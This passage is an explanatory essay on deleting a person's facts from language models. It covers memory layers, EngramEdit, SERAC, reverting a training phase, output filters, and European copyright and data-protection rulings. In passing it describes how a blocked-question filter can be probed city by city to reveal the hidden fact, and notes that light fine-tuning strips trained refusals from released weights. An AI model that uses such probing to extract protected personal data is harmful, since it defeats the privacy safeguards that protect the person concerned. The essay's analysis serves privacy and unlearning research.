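The number α starts at 0.01, so the memory has little influence at first. After a round of general training for the memory, the researchers trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions, updating 512 of the 16,384 rows in each memory layer at every step. These are the results with the newer scoring rule:

| Method | Medical questions (%) | Prediction error on Wikipedia text (perplexity) | TriviaQA (%) |
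|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory replaces three layers | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Memory added to them | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Adapter (LoRA) | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| All weights trained | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The model learned less medicine with the added memory than with the other training methods, but it kept almost all its old trivia. That is good for an operator who wants to add knowledge, but it doesn't help Ana, because the model also keeps her birthplace. Even discarding three layers lowered the model's trivia score by only about 30%. Nobody chose which answers it would lose, and some of them may still be in the remaining weights.

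The new facts should be easier to remove, although none of these studies tested deletion. In the additive version, setting α to zero deletes everything the memory learned and restores the original Qwen exactly, because training never changed its other weights. Deleting one new fact is harder, because the facts share rows. The medical training took 11,250 steps, so each row received about 350 updates on average. Lin and colleagues' table is much larger, but if each of their facts had changed 500 rows chosen at random, about 39% of the rows changed for one fact would also have changed for another. An operator who expects deletion requests would do better to give every new fact its own record.

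### Changing the answer

Some newer models already have a table that pretraining filled, in which short sequences of words select the rows. Cai and colleagues use such a table to replace facts. Their method, EngramEdit, first works out how the table's output at the subject's name would have to change for the model to give the new answer. It then looks for changes to the rows that would produce this, by solving

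U* = arg min ‖A·U − B‖² + Σ λ_j · ‖u_j‖²

The matrix A has a line for each phrasing of each fact and a column for each table row, with a 1 wherever that phrasing reads that row and a 0 elsewhere. B holds the wanted changes in output, and U holds the changes u_j to the rows. The penalties λ_j are larger for short or common sequences, which many unrelated sentences also read. The solution is

U* = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ · Aᵀ · B

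where Λ is a matrix with the penalties on its diagonal.

The phrasings "Where was Ana Ruiz" and "The birthplace of Ana Ruiz" both read the table row for "Ana Ruiz". The first also reads the row for "was Ana Ruiz", and the second reads the row for "of Ana Ruiz". In this example, each row holds a single number, and the output should rise by 1 for both phrasings. With a penalty of 0.4 on the short sequence and 0.1 on each long one, the best solution raises the "Ana Ruiz" row by 0.31 and each of the others by 0.63. The output then rises by 0.94 for each phrasing. It rises by 0.31 for a phrasing that reads only the shared row, and for any other sentence about Ana that reads it.

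Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits from each of two collections of facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters.

| Questions | CounterFact, before → after (%) | ZsRE, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The edited question | 9.5 → 99.5 | 36.9 → 97.3 |
| Other phrasings of it | 11.2 → 97.0 | 36.5 → 93.7 |
| Unrelated questions | 86.8 → 85.2 | 41.6 → 38.3 |

These are excellent scores for an editing method, and the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. The new facts were less reliable in longer chains of reasoning. When the model reasoned step by step, it correctly answered 37% of questions that combined two facts and 15% of those that combined four. It still did much better than models edited with the other methods.

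The CounterFact and ZsRE scores don't measure whether an edit removes the old fact. In CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit changes Ana's birthplace from Cádiz to Lugo, and the model now gives "Lugo" a probability of 0.50 and "Cádiz" 0.30. The edit counts as a success, although a model that had never learned her birthplace would give "Cádiz" about 0.005. ZsRE checks only whether the model's top choices spell out the new answer.

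Here we also know that the old contents survive, because EngramEdit stores its changes in separate vectors that it adds to the table's output, leaving the pretrained table and the backbone unchanged. When Cai and colleagues switched off a fact's changes, about five vectors on average, the edit failed on 89% of the prompts where it had worked. Anyone who has the files, not just the operator, can therefore withdraw an edit cleanly.

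An older approach stores the edits outside the model. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced SERAC, which adds a list of edits, a classifier and a small second model. For each question, the classifier estimates the probability that each edit applies. If one does, the second model answers using the question and the most relevant edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

For Ana, the list might say that her birthplace is unknown. SERAC's classifier checks whether a question falls within an edit's scope instead of matching exact words, so it may recognise rewordings that share no phrase with the original question. But any rewording it misses goes to a model that still stores Cádiz as her birthplace. The list also has to name Ana and the detail she wanted deleted, just as a permanent "unknown" row does.

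### Keeping the means to undo a training phase

A developer can prepare for deletion by training on private facts in a separate phase and saving the weights before and after it. Deletion is harder when other training follows, as it usually does. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026), a preprint from the company Sideplane AI, considers a model that learns private facts and is then safety-trained to refuse questions about the people concerned. The developer later wants to remove the facts but keep the refusals.

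θ_A denotes the weights before the private phase, θ_AM the weights just after it, and θ_AMS the released weights. The target is θ_AS, the weights that the same safety training would have produced without the private phase. Safety training has altered the effect of the private phase's change, Δ = θ_AM − θ_A, so subtracting Δ from the released weights would not reliably give θ_AS.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 1. The private phase raises it to 1.4, and safety training then halves it and adds 1, so the released weight is 1.7. Without the private phase it would be 1.5, which is the target. Subtracting the private phase's change, Δ = 0.4, from the released weight gives 1.3, which is too low. Sweeney's method instead runs the safety training again from θ_A − Δ, or 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and ends at 1.3. Half the difference between the two results, (1.7 − 1.3) ÷ 2 = 0.2, is the private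 phase's remaining effect on the released weight. Subtracting it from 1.7 gives 1.5.

In this example, subtracting half of Δ would also have worked. In a real network, safety training changes the direction of Δ as well as its size, and Sweeney proves that no multiple of Δ can then correct the main error. The general formula is

θ_new = θ_AMS − λ · Δ − γ · (J − Δ)

where J is half the difference between the two safety-trained models. The developer chooses λ and γ by testing several combinations on a separate set of questions. With both at 1, θ_new is simply the average of the two models.

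Sweeney tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, each of which had learned 64 secret codes. The refusal score is 0 if an edited model refuses no better than the released one and 1 if it matches the target. The method scored higher than simple subtraction in all 60 trials, by an average of 0.33 to 0.44 depending on the model. Both methods left the true codes hard to tell from decoys. A repeat with new data gave the same result in all 70 trials, including ten on a model with 8 billion parameters. Gradient ascent also hid the codes, but on two of the models it destroyed the refusal behaviour the developer wanted to keep, with scores between −15 and −55.

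The method's weakness is that it needs another full run of the safety training. A developer who can afford that could start the run from θ_A instead and get the exact target model. Sweeney argues that editing preserves features of the released model that come from its particular training history. This may matter to a company that has already tested that model thoroughly, but the retrained model is plainly better for deletion. Either option is affordable only because a copy of θ_A was saved.

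Sweeney leaves attacks designed to extract the secrets as an open problem, and reports no test of whether retraining would bring the secrets back. The method also requires that the model learned the unwanted facts in a separate training phase. It suits a company that fine-tuned a model on customer files, but Ana's birthplace was in the general pretraining text, so the developer has no weights from just before the model learned it.

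### Blocking the answer

A company that runs its own model can check questions and replies with a separate program. This is quick and reversible and doesn't affect the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, describes suppressing outputs as enough against casual questions, but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works. It also describes suppression as enough against ordinary attempts to extract copyrighted text word for word, which seems right because a program can compare each reply with the protected text.

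A birthplace is harder for a filter to recognise. A filter that blocks replies containing both "Ana Ruiz" and "Cádiz" would also block a reply saying that she is speaking at a conference there. It would miss "Yes" in reply to "Was she born in Cádiz?" If the filter also blocks questions containing the two names, somebody could find her birthplace by asking about 200 cities in turn and seeing which question is blocked. It is safer to refuse every question about where she was born, whichever city it mentions.

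Blocking the answer could work as a temporary measure until the company trains its next model without Ana's interview. The new model would lack her birthplace if the company also found and removed the other documents that mention it, such as her cousin's blog.

None of this works once the company has released the weights. A filter is a separate program, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without one. Refusals trained into the weights come with the model, but a little fine-tuning can remove them. The company can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded, quantized, fine-tuned or used to train other models.

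Released copies are a problem for editable stores too. If a developer publishes a model together with its database, deleting Ana's record changes only the developer's copy. A developer who releases the weights but keeps the database on its own servers can still delete the record for everyone, if nobody has copied it and the weights do not also contain the fact.

The experiments described here all used test copies of models rather than production models. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data.

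### Whether the weights contain a copy

In November 2025, two courts considered whether a model's weights contain the works used to train it, and they described weights very differently. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court ruled that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself reproduction under copyright law, separate from showing them to a user. An exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data, but not memorising the lyrics in the model.

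According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's replies and decided that they were too long and complex to match by chance, so it did not need to find the lyrics in the weights. This reasoning is sound for a song, but it would be weaker for a single reply about Ana, since a guess among 200 cities is right one time in 200. The comparison also can't show that the lyrics are absent, because a model that doesn't produce them may still hold them.

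The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A filter could prevent the model from showing the lyrics to users, but if the weights contain them, they would still be stored. The judgment isn't final, and lecture slides from April 2026 list an appeal as pending (Förster, 2026).

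A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy". Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that the judge accepted that an infringing article can be intangible but held that it must contain a copy. The judge found that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted by Sookman (2025) in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

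The judge has since given Getty permission to appeal. Tobitt (2025) reports that the appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", and that the judge thought it could have far-reaching effects on AI models and software in general.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws to different models and the Munich court had replies that matched the lyrics. A model can also memorise some training examples almost exactly while learning only general patterns from the rest, so neither ruling shows that weights always contain copies or that they never do. Neither directly helps Ana, because copyright protects the words of a song, not a fact such as where someone was born.

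### What data protection law asks

Ana's request comes under the General Data Protection Regulation. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* explains that when a company has processed personal data unlawfully, the person concerned can ask for its erasure under Article 17, and a data protection authority can order it without a request. It adds that erasure may be technically complex for AI models.

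A company might reply that its weights contain only numbers and no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, addressed this in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Authorities should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Before accepting that it is, they should have enough evidence that, with reasonable means:

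- nobody can extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model
- the model's replies do not relate to those people.

The Board asks what personal data someone could obtain from a model, so the law can still apply to a company whose model has no readable entry for Ana. If the chatbot answers "Cádiz" whenever someone asks where she was born, the company will struggle to argue that the model is anonymous. Changing her birthplace to Lugo probably wouldn't make it anonymous either, because the Board recognises that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate.

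The case is less clear if the chatbot refuses to answer but its weights still hold the fact. The means that count include those that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The company's engineers could train a model on other people's birthplaces, and so could many people who have downloaded the weights. I think an authority could fairly ask for this test, although the answer may depend on whether anyone has a reason to do the training.

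*The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a lawyer's commentary, says that when a company has developed a model unlawfully, authorities can fine the company or order it to delete the training data or even the model. But Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that if the company can show it made the model anonymous before putting it into use, the earlier unlawful processing should not make that use unlawful. This gives developers a strong reason to want unlearning they can prove.

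The Board observes that AI models usually contain no records that someone could isolate. A model that looks facts up in a database does have such records, so its developer could at least show an authority that Ana's row has been deleted. The authority would still have to test what the model outputs about her with the database switched off.
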